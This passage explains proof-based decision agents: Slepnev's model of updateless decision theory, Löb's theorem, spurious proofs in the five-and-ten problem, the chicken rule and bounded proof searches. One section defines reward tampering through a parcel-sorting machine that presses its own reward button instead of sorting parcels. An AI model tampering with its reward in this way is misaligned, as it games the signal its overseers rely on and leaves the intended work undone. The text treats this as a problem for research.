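# How agents that act on proofs about their own actions behave, and whether they tamper with their reward

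## What a proof-based agent is, and what it means to tamper with a reward

A proof-based agent is a program that searches for formal proofs about what follows from each action it could output, then takes the action with the best result it has proved. Nobody uses such agents for practical work, since searching through all proofs up to some length is far too slow even on toy problems. Decision theorists study them because the agent and the world around it are both short programs, so the agent's choice is a mathematical fact that a person can work out on paper.

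The agent's own code is part of the world it reasons about, so a proof about the world can also be a proof about what the agent will do. The agent's response to a proof can be what makes the proven sentence true. A related difficulty is that the equipment that produces an agent's reward may also be part of the world, in which case some of the agent's actions may alter it.

### The agent and its world

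Causal decision theory, the most common theory of rational choice, treats a decision as though nothing had caused it. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, a newer theory set out to correct this fault. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed that the deciding program should have access to its own source code and should treat the physical universe as a larger program that runs it as a subroutine, so that choosing an output determines how the larger program runs. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory because the agent does not explicitly revise its probabilities when it observes something. The agent was to work out the consequences of each output by consulting a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, but Dai did not specify how that subroutine worked.

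Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, filled the blank with a search for proofs. He credited the idea behind his version to Vladimir Nesov, and behind that to Dai and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Call the agent program A() and the world program U(). A() returns an action. U() may call A(), and it returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Both programs are deterministic, neither takes any input, and A() has the source code of both. Its rule is:

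1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u, where a is an action and u a utility.
2. Among the sentences with a proof, find the one with the highest u.
3. Return the a in that sentence.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor fills two boxes before the agent chooses. The first box always holds 1,000 dollars. The second holds 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only the second box, and nothing if the predictor expects it to take both. With action 1 for taking the second box alone and action 2 for taking both, the world program is:

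```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

The sentences A()=1 → U()=1000000 and A()=2 → U()=1000 both have short proofs that don't require examining the code of A(). The agent finds both proofs and returns 1.

U() has no parameter, so the agent has no setting to adjust. Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that replacing each call to A() with the code of A() leaves a constant program, whose code alone fixes its output. The agent still controls that output, because it determines whether A()=1 is true, and the value of U() follows from that.

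Readers of both posts asked why the agent needs proofs when it could replace the calls to A() with each action in turn, run the result, and choose the action with the best outcome. Nesov answered with a variant in which the predictor runs a different program, A2(), which always returns the same action as A() but looks nothing like it. An agent that varies only the visible calls to A() treats the second box as already full or empty, so it takes both boxes. A proof-searching agent takes only one box if the proof that A2() and A() return the same action is short enough for it to find.

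### How each program can contain the other

A() needs the text of U(), which includes the text of A(), so copying each into the other would never end. Quining avoids this by letting a program reproduce its own source code. The program stores a template of itself with one gap, and fills the gap with a quotation of the template to produce its complete text. It can then pass that text to a proof search. So A() only has to store U() with a gap at each call to A(), and fill those gaps with its own text. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connects its agent and universe programs by quining.

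Arithmetic has a counterpart, the diagonal lemma. Logicians assign a number to every formula, its Gödel number, so that sentences about numbers can also be sentences about formulas. The lemma says that for any property B that a suitable theory can express, there is a sentence S for which the theory proves "S if and only if the Gödel number of S has property B". McGill University's *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* describes how Gödel did this by formalizing a phrase about the result of substituting that same phrase into itself. Arbital's *Diagonal lemma*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, treats quining as the same device in computing. A sentence about a program that searches for proofs of that same sentence is therefore an ordinary sentence of arithmetic.

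### What PA proves

The agent's proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine must be able to check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. PA has axioms for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. It also includes induction: if zero has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

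Arithmetic can express statements about programs, because a finished run of a program is a finite list of states, and a single number can encode such a list. "A() returns 1" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Whenever a program returns 1, PA proves this by checking the run step by step. For A(), such a proof has to retrace the entire proof search, so it is far longer than any proof examined in the search. The agent can therefore be deterministic and have access to all of its own code, yet still not learn its own action this way.

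A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. This matters because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a theory that is consistent but not sound, since the axiom is false. Most results about proof-based agents assume that PA is sound, or at least that it proves nothing false about what programs return.

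### Provability inside arithmetic, and Löb's theorem

Since proofs are finite sequences of formulas, numbers can encode them too. For each sentence P there is an arithmetical sentence □P (read "box P"), which means that some number encodes a PA proof of P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, separates this carefully from PA ⊢ P. The second notation is our own statement, from outside the theory, that a proof exists, while □P is a sentence that PA can use in its proofs. Three facts, the derivability conditions, connect them:

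1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). PA proves that its theorems are closed under drawing consequences.
3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem of PA.

One might expect a fourth, □P → P: if P has a proof, then P is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes every sentence of this form. PA itself proves hardly any of the interesting ones. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it proves □P → P only in the cases where it already proves P. Stated as a rule, Löb's theorem is:

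If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

PA also proves Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. If P is 0=1, then □P → P means that PA is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and that sentence is true but has no proof. Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable and therefore true.

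Programs that act on proofs can make the premise of Löb's theorem true through their actions. Levine explains this with FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves P, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so P is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and both programs cooperate. This outcome is good, but the argument does not depend on P being good.

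### Conditionals about actions not taken

The arrow in A()=a → U()=u is the material conditional of ordinary logic. Its truth depends only on the truth of its two parts:

| X and Y | both true | X true, Y false | X false, Y true | both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | true | false | true | true |

In the last two columns, X is false and the conditional is true whether or not Y is. Such a conditional is called vacuously true. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1. Then A()=2 is false, so A()=2 → U()=1000, A()=2 → U()=0 and A()=2 → U()=1000000000 are all true. Every conditional that starts from an action the agent does not take is likewise true. In everyday speech, "if you had taken both boxes, you would have got a billion" is a false claim about what would have happened, but a material conditional is not a claim about what would have happened.

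An agent that relied only on whether these conditionals are true could therefore choose very badly. In a comment on Slepnev's post, a reader imagined an agent that relies on estimates of how probable they are. Suppose U() returns 1000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent assigns 99 percent probability to both A()=1 → U()=1 and A()=2 → U()=5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first vacuously, but relying on them leaves the agent with 995 less than it would have got by returning 1.

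Slepnev's rule relies on provability being a narrower test than truth. If PA proved both A()=2 → U()=1000 and A()=2 → U()=2000 in Newcomb's problem, it would also prove that A() is not 2, because U() has only one value. A few steps later it would prove A()=2 → U()=1000000000. If the length limit left room for those steps, the agent would find this proof and return 2, and PA would then prove both that A() is 2 and that it is not. So if PA is consistent and the limit leaves that room, the agent finds no conditional that conflicts with the sensible one for each action. The agent cannot complete this argument itself, because the argument relies on the consistency of PA. This limitation is useful, because an agent that could prove in advance that it will not return 2 could also prove that returning 2 implies any utility at all.

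The protection holds only if the agent finishes its search before it acts and can find the sensible proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, a choice between 5 and 10 dollars, an agent that acts on the first suitable proof it finds can take the 5 because of Löb's theorem.

### The reward signal, and tampering with it

In all these examples, the programmer writes the utility directly into U(). In other models, the agent receives a number from its environment. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, the environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The mathematics takes the reward as given, but in a physical machine something has to produce it, such as a sensor, a counter or a person at a keyboard.

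The reward signal is the physical reading an agent receives of how well it is doing, as distinct from the thing the reading is meant to measure. Suppose a machine sorts parcels, a supervisor presses a button each time a parcel lands in the right bin, and a counter records the number of presses. That count is the reward signal, and it is meant to measure how many parcels the machine has sorted correctly. The two numbers agree as long as only the supervisor presses the button. But if the machine's arm can reach the button, the machine can raise the count without sorting any parcels.

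That is reward tampering, or wireheading, which means changing the process that produces the reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. Rewiring the counter would also be tampering. The definition covers what the machine does, not whether it has any reason to do it. Whether it has a reason depends in part on whether its utility is the count or the parcels, and this distinction is important in theories of when agents tamper.

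Demski and Garrabrant contrast two kinds of agent, and the contrast shows why proofs about oneself and reward tampering are related problems. Their first agent plays a video game. It sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can treat the whole game as a function from button presses to results. They call such agents dualistic, and AIXI is one. Because the player is outside the game, it can predict the game without proving anything about itself, and the wiring behind its score is not an object in the game that it could manipulate. The second kind of agent is embedded, which means that it is made of the same stuff as its environment and its choice is a fact about that environment. It may need to prove things about itself to predict its environment, and the wiring behind its reward is an object there that it could manipulate. Patrick LaVictoire, whose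 introduction appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), gives a similar reason for the institute's interest in Löb's theorem, which illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm counts its own output as part of the universe. If the parcel sorter is a proof-based agent, U() has to describe the button, the counter, and the search for proofs that decides whether the arm moves towards the button.

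## How Löb's theorem leads an agent to the worse action

Demski and Garrabrant describe a short program that faces the five-and-ten problem and takes the 5-dollar bill instead of the 10 without making a logical error. Their argument uses Löb's theorem, so it helps to understand first why the theorem holds.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof needs only the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, works through a version with a limit on the length of every proof. Without the limits, his argument is the ordinary one. Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. The proof then reaches PA ⊢ P as follows:

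1. PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S for which this holds.
2. PA ⊢ S → (□S → P). This is one half of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(S → (□S → P)). The first condition turns any theorem into a theorem with a box in front.
4. PA ⊢ □S → □(□S → P). The second condition distributes the box in line 3.
5. PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □P). The second condition distributes the box again.
6. PA ⊢ □S → □□S. This is the third condition.
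7. PA ⊢ □S → □P. This follows from lines 5 and 6.
8. PA ⊢ □S → P. This follows from line 7 and the assumption that PA ⊢ □P → P.
9. PA ⊢ S. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. PA ⊢ □S. This is the first condition again, applied to line 9.
11. PA ⊢ P. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

S amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Lines 1 to 7 hold for any P. We use the assumption only at line 8, to get from "P has a proof" to P.

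### The agent that takes the 5

Demski and Garrabrant's agent and universe are these two programs:

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y),  with x and y from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

The agent takes the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 is better. This design looks sensible, because one would expect the agent never to find such a proof.

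Let P be the sentence "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0". It has the form that the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. Suppose for the moment that the search covers every proof, however long. No actual program can do that, but the idealization keeps the argument short, and a finite search turns out to behave in the same way. PA proves each of the following:

1. □P → A()=5. If P has a proof, the search finds at least one proof with x > y, and any such proof makes the agent return 5.
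2. A()=5 → U()=5. This can be read off the code of U().
3. A()=5 → (A()=10 → U()=0). If the agent returns 5, then A()=10 is false, so the conditional is vacuously true.
4. A()=5 → P. Lines 2 and 3 supply the two halves of P.
5. □P → P. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

Line 5 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and returns 5, and U() returns 5.

A() is deterministic, so P doesn't change from false to true at some moment during the run. What changes is how much the code has settled. Before the agent's output is known, the first half of P is already certain, because U() pays 5 for the 5 whatever the agent does. The second half is still open, since it is true if the agent returns 5 and false if it returns 10. The agent's output decides which column of this table applies:

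| | if A() returns 10 | if A() returns 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A()=5 → U()=5 | true, vacuously | true, both parts true |
| A()=10 → U()=0 | false, since U()=10 | true, vacuously |
| P | false | true |

The bottom row shows that P is true exactly when the agent takes the 5. In this world, a proof that the 10 is worthless is therefore also a proof that the agent will take the 5. (The chicken rule, which has an agent take an action at once if the theory proves that it won't, is aimed at proofs of this kind.) The agent's search allows two other sentences with x > y, but both are false whichever bill the agent takes. So if PA is sound, the agent takes the 5 exactly when PA proves that it does.

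Henkin asked about this kind of sentence. Löb's theorem implies that P has a proof, so P is true and the agent does not fall back on the 10, although most people would guess that no proof exists.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on the proof and doesn't take the 10. They also point out that the error is stable. A longer search won't correct it, because P is a theorem and the search will still find it, and neither will experience, because an agent that never takes the 10 never sees the result of taking it.

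People also have odd thoughts about options they are going to reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone about to take a $10 bill who thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5 bill instead. The thought is absurd but harmless, because it counts against the worse bill. The formal agent has an equally absurd belief about the better bill, so it takes the $5 bill and ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

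### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent treats the two bills differently. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 if it doesn't. If the bills swap places in the agent's code, so that it looks for proofs with y > x and falls back on the 5, the agent quickly proves that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10, and it takes the 10.

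A fairer agent would look for a proof of any sentence of the right form, stop at the first one it finds, and take whichever action has the higher number. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the sentence "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=10" follows almost at once from the code of U() and so has a very short proof.

The earlier derivation fails for this agent at line 1. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, points out that even if P has a proof, the agent may not act on it, because the agent may already have stopped at a proof that favours the 10. To restore line 1, PA would have to prove that no such proof comes before the proof of P.

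The following argument can be formalized in PA. Suppose P has a proof but a rival's proof comes first. The agent then takes the 10. PA can prove this by retracing the run, and can also prove that U() returns 10. But PA also proves P, which implies that U() returns 0 when the agent takes the 10. So PA is inconsistent. Anyone who trusts PA would conclude that P and a rival never both have proofs. That step can't be made within PA, because PA does not prove its own consistency.

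The proof about U() protects this agent only while it stays short. Demski and Garrabrant suggest replacing the universe with one that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict. An ordinary proof that the 10 pays 10 then has to work through the complications, while a spurious proof can skip them because it doesn't have to establish what the 10 really pays. They conclude that the shortest proof will be the spurious one, but they don't derive this, and the gap at line 1 remains for an agent that accepts proofs in favour of either bill. The clearest worked example has a searcher that accepts only one kind of proof.

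### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, and two other participants in the discussion asked for a formal example. Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent leaves the searching to another program, Q(). It receives a proof from Q(), checks that the proof is valid, and takes the action that the proof recommends:

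```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u:
        return a
    otherwise: choose an action by some other means
```

Action 1 brings 5, and any other action brings 10. The proof has to mention the agent's output on that same proof, but it can't quote itself in full, because no text can contain a complete copy of itself plus something more. Slepnev solves this by having the proof refer to Q(), the program that generates it.

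X is the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5". Q() goes through all proofs until it finds one of X, then returns it. If X has a proof, Q() finds it, A() checks it and returns 1, and U() returns 5, so the first half of X is true and the second half is vacuously true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q() therefore returns a valid proof that action 1 is best, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

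The proof is valid, so checking it more carefully would not have helped the agent. Q() differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in that it ignores a short proof that action 2 brings 10 and that no other action brings more. The derivation did not depend on 5 being a poor result. It needed only a proof that action 1 brings 5 and the fact that the agent acts on a proof it accepts. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make an agent of this kind choose arbitrary actions, so guaranteeing that every proof is valid does not make a proof searcher safe to use.

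He also points out that nobody has to build such a searcher on purpose. Suppose we add a long computation to the "otherwise" branch of U(), just before it returns 10. A natural proof that action 2 is best becomes much longer because it has to follow the computation to the end, while the spurious proof that action 1 is best stays about as long as before. The spurious proof covers the other actions with the conditional A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5. This conditional is true because the agent takes action 1, so the proof can leave out the long branch.

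A programmer might reasonably have the searcher start with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. Suppose it spends its whole budget on proofs in favour of action 1 before it considers any in favour of action 2. No proof for action 2 can then be found first, so a proof of X guarantees that the agent takes action 1. The fairer five-and-ten agent could not establish this at line 1, but here it holds and the Löb argument goes through. An agent that tries its actions in turn and stops at the first one it can prove best may therefore take an action merely because it came first on the list.

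Slepnev's agent of 2010 avoids this weakness by finishing its search before it acts.

Slepnev also considers a version of U() in which the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is the right choice in this version, but the agent may take it because of the spurious proof. In that case, the good result is not evidence that the agent's reasoning was sound, and someone who tested the agent only on this version would not see the error.

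### Searches of limited length

So far the five-and-ten agent has searched through every possible proof, but a real program has to stop at some length. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters". An agent with a limit of k characters acts on P if □ₖP is true, but □P doesn't guarantee that it will, because the shortest proof of P might be longer than k characters. This affects the argument because Löb's theorem, as proved above, is about □, and each step of its proof makes the proofs involved longer.

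The agent does not have to run out of budget when it reasons about its own reasoning. In a similar case, two FairBots with limited budgets cooperate if the budgets are large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and he reports that all of them either gave the wrong answer or argued invalidly for the right one. Most expected an endless regress that would use up the budget.

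Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem deals with a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and a computable function f that sets the length limit. If the theory proves

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold k̂ such that the theory proves

for all k > k̂, p(k).

The theorem holds only if f grows fast enough relative to E, which Critch calls the proof expansion function. If a sentence has a proof of k characters, the theory can prove in at most E(k) characters that such a proof exists. For every constant c, the limit f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c log k).

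The logarithm appears because writing k takes only about log k characters in Critch's theory, which is PA, or something similar, with numbers written in binary and abbreviations allowed. Suppose the theory has a single proof, N characters long, that p(k) holds for every k above the threshold. A proof of p(k) for one particular k then needs only a few more lines to substitute the number. The result has about 2N + log k characters, plus a constant. The budget k grows much faster than this, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

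For the five-and-ten agent, p(k) is the sentence P for an agent with budget k, and f(k) = k. Lines 1 to 5 of the derivation hold with □ₖ in place of □, because any proof of P within the budget makes the agent take the 5. So for every large enough k, P has a proof within the budget, and the agent finds it and takes the 5. An agent with a budget smaller than the length of P finds no proof and takes the 10, so it gets more money than an agent with a large budget.

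How fast f must grow depends on E. Critch argues that E should be roughly linear for practical theorem provers, since numbers can encode proofs compactly and a machine can check each step in time proportional to its length. In that case f only has to outgrow log k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16 for a specific system, PA with two extra constants that stand for the actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and takes up about 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines.

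The weaker bound is enough because the Löb argument uses E only on proofs whose length is some power of log k, and a polynomial in log k still grows more slowly than k, though k may have to be very large before it overtakes the polynomial. Leaving out all constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k does not drop below k for good until k is about 2¹⁰⁸, a 33-digit number. So the bound proves that a threshold exists but does not show that any real computer could reach it, although the true threshold could be far lower.

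Levine lists the missing figure as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard proof system, would give the budget at which arguments like this one begin to apply. As a first step, he suggests writing two small agents in a weak system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Someone could also write the five-and-ten agent in a weak system and record the budget at which it switches to the 5.

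Limited budgets also make it clearer why the fairer agent is hard to mislead. To mislead it, PA would have to prove that the search finds no rival before it finds P, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such facts can require long proofs. They describe a program that searches, with budget k, for a proof that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, the search fails and the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits in k symbols.

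In general, a proof that a search fails may need a larger budget than the search itself, but how much larger is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the older question of how many symbols a theory needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less. The proof can't be shorter than some fixed positive power of n, but nobody knows whether about n symbols would be enough. Proving a self-fulfilling sentence such as P doesn't require proving that a search fails, so its proof fits within the agent's budget once the budget is large enough.

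### Whether the agent is rigged

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses the difficulty at line 1 to object to the whole example. If the agent stops at any proof that compares the two bills, PA can't prove that a proof of P leads it to take the 5. If the agent ignores everything except P, the step is valid, but then someone has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary sentence. Such an agent can only take the 5 or run forever, so its poor performance is unsurprising. On this view, the argument confuses "P has a proof" with "the agent finds a proof of P before anything else stops it".

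One reply to the post grants that the breakdown is not inevitable, and that often one can produce it only by altering an algorithm, deliberately breaking it to learn something. But the underlying question does not depend on the particular algorithm. An agent that is going to take the 10 has to consider taking the 5, and it needs some account of how it would have reasoned in that case.

The objection is right about agents that stop at the first proof of either kind, but it doesn't fit Demski and Garrabrant's program. That program accepts any proof that the 5 is better, not only a proof of P, and it takes the 10 by default if its budget is too small to find one, so it can't run forever. It is vulnerable because only proofs in favour of the 5 can affect its choice. A programmer could easily write that rule as a precaution, making the safe action the default and requiring a proof before the agent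 does anything else.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a case in which experts overlooked the same mechanism. DIMCID is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. With a large enough proof budget, it defects against a program that always cooperates. Critch and two co-authors stated in 2022 that it would cooperate, which seems obvious because such an opponent never defects. But if DIMCID finds a proof of the quoted sentence, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the sentence is vacuously true. PA can verify this, and by the bounded Löb theorem the sentence then has a proof within the budget.

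DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, and the proof does not depend on the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues also checked this in Lean. DIMCID's designers wanted it to defect only when cooperation would go unrewarded, but they wrote that condition as a material conditional about an action the program might not take.

### Uncertainty about the hardware

Another common response is that no real agent can be certain what it will do. Even if it knows its source code perfectly, it can't be sure of its hardware, and a fault could always make it take the other bill. If the agent is never sure of its action, perhaps it never treats taking the 10 as impossible.

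Demski and Garrabrant answer that the spurious proof often survives. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95 percent. Let H be the sentence "the machine is running A() correctly, in the world U()", and suppose the agent gives H a probability of 95 percent. It now searches for proofs of sentences that begin with "if H". If it finds a proof of H → P, it values the 5 at no less than 0.95 × 5, or 4.75. It values the 10 at no more than 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, even if it assumes the best for the remaining 5 percent.

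So if H is true, the agent takes the 5, which makes P true. PA can prove all of this, so it proves □(H → P) → (H → P). By Löb's theorem it proves H → P, and the agent takes the 5 as before, since the uncertainty only adds the condition H to the sentence the agent proves.

Uncertainty helps agents more when they work with probabilities instead of proofs. Such an agent rates an action by the results it expects given that it takes the action. This means dividing by the probability that it takes the action, so if the agent is certain that it won't, it has to divide zero by zero. A small chance of a hardware fault makes the divisor positive, so the calculation works. But the answer may poorly predict what the action would normally lead to, because the agent takes the action only when its hardware has failed.

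Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and much else would go wrong. The agent therefore expects disaster from going right, even if the right-hand path is good. This expectation keeps it on the left, so it still goes right only when its circuits are damaged. Deliberate exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries each action on purpose, would at least give it cases of going right with its circuits intact.

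## Acting against any proof of one's own action

The conclusion of a spurious proof comes true because the agent avoids the action that the proof makes look bad. Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to have the agent immediately take any action that the theory proves it will not take, which makes the proven sentence false. A sound theory proves no false sentences, so it never proves that the agent will not take an action.

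Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the chicken rule with the classic argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. If such a program existed, another program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. Similarly, an agent following the chicken rule searches for proofs about its own action and acts against any it finds.

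### The rule and the oracle

Slepnev built the rule into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where he calls it playing chicken with the universe:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves A() ≠ a: return a
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves A()=a → U()=u
        if some action has no such u: give up
    return the action with the highest u
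```

The first loop is the chicken rule. If it returns no action, the agent moves on to the rest, which is the usual comparison of proven utilities.

To run the first loop, the agent has to find out whether PA proves a sentence. No ordinary program can always do this. A search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it will never end if none does. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program ever stops. The agent uses it to check a program that searches for a proof of A() ≠ a and stops only if it finds one, so a proof exists if the program stops.

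One reader objected that an oracle for ordinary programs can't answer questions about programs that call the oracle, as A() does. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about proof searches, which don't call the oracle, and never about whether A() halts. The proofs are about A(), so proving things about it in PA requires some assumptions about the oracle, but Slepnev's argument seems to require only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

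The oracle removes the limit on proof length in Slepnev's 2010 agent, an arbitrary number that nothing in U() determines. With the oracle, PA also can't prove which action the agent takes. PA can prove what an ordinary program does by retracing its run, but this agent's run depends on the oracle's answers that no proof exists, and no finite computation can confirm those answers.

### Why the rule works

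Assume that PA is sound. The argument then has three steps:

1. PA proves A() ≠ a for no action a. If it did so for some action, the first loop would return an action that PA had proved the agent would not take, so PA would have proved something false.
2. PA never proves two different utilities for the same action. If it did, it would also prove A() ≠ a, because U() has only one value. Step 1 rules this out.
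3. So each action has at most one proven utility. If PA can prove the sensible conditional for an action, that is the one the agent finds.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's first loop returns nothing. The agent then proves A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=10, which both follow from the code of U(). It can't prove a different utility for either action, so it takes the 10. For the same reason, it takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem.

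The Löb argument that led the earlier agent to the 5 now fails at its first line. It used the sentence P, "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0", and began with □P → A()=5. Suppose the new agent checks the 10 first in its first loop. PA then proves each of these:

1. □P → □(A() ≠ 10). P implies that taking the 10 pays 0, but by the code of U() it pays 10, so a proof of P yields a proof that the agent doesn't take the 10.
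2. □(A() ≠ 10) → A()=10. This is the chicken rule.
3. A()=10 → not P. The agent takes the 10 and U() returns 10, so the second half of P is false.
4. □P → not P. This follows from lines 1 to 3.

Löb's theorem needs □P → P, and line 4 is the reverse. If PA proved P, it would also prove □P and therefore "not P", so it would be inconsistent.

Slepnev first wrote that breaking the rule would make the theory inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" when a reader corrected him. The difference matters if the agent's proofs are in a theory that is consistent but unsound, such as PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose the agent checks the 5 first. The theory proves that it is itself inconsistent, so it proves that every sentence has a proof in it, including A() ≠ 5. It therefore proves that the agent returns 5 at the first check, and so that A() ≠ 10. But the theory is in fact consistent,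 so it doesn't prove A() ≠ 5. The real agent finds no proof at the first check, then finds the proof of A() ≠ 10 at the second and takes the 10. It would take the second action on its list whatever the actions paid.

In the comments on the post, two readers worked out what the rule requires of PA when there are two actions. If PA is consistent, it doesn't refute the first action that the agent checks. For PA not to refute the second action either, it must also not prove its own inconsistency. Both conditions hold if PA is sound.

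PA cannot prove that the rule works, because the argument relies on PA's soundness. The rule responds only to proofs in the theory named in the agent's code, here PA. This resolves the puzzle of another reader, who pointed out that any theory that proves A()=10 also proves A() ≠ 5, which should trigger the rule. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that PA is sound, so a person can prove in ZFC that the agent takes the 10, and that proof doesn't trigger the rule. If the agent's own proofs were in ZFC, the person would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

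The agent gives up when PA cannot prove what utility some action yields. A reader suggested counting such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run, but he was reluctant to call its choice optimal. The program's last line also requires the agent to tell which of two utilities is higher. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general.

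### Whether a milder rule would do

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that a simple class of agents needs the chicken rule. The rule can seem self-defeating because it keeps the agent from learning something true about itself.

Benson-Tilsen's agents have an oracle but no explicit chicken rule. For each action a, the agent goes through a list of candidate utilities in a fixed order and records the first u for which PA proves A()=a → U()=u. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Benson-Tilsen assumes that PA always proves the correct utility. Under this assumption, the agent records either the correct utility or the first one on the list. If PA also proves a wrong utility for an action, it proves that the agent doesn't take that action, so it proves every conditional that starts from the action, including the one for the first utility on the list.

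The first candidate therefore decides how the agent would respond to a proof about its own action. Suppose, in the five-and-ten problem, the list for the 10 starts with 0 and the list for the 5 starts with 5. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and take the 5. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() ≠ 10, so the agent takes the 5.

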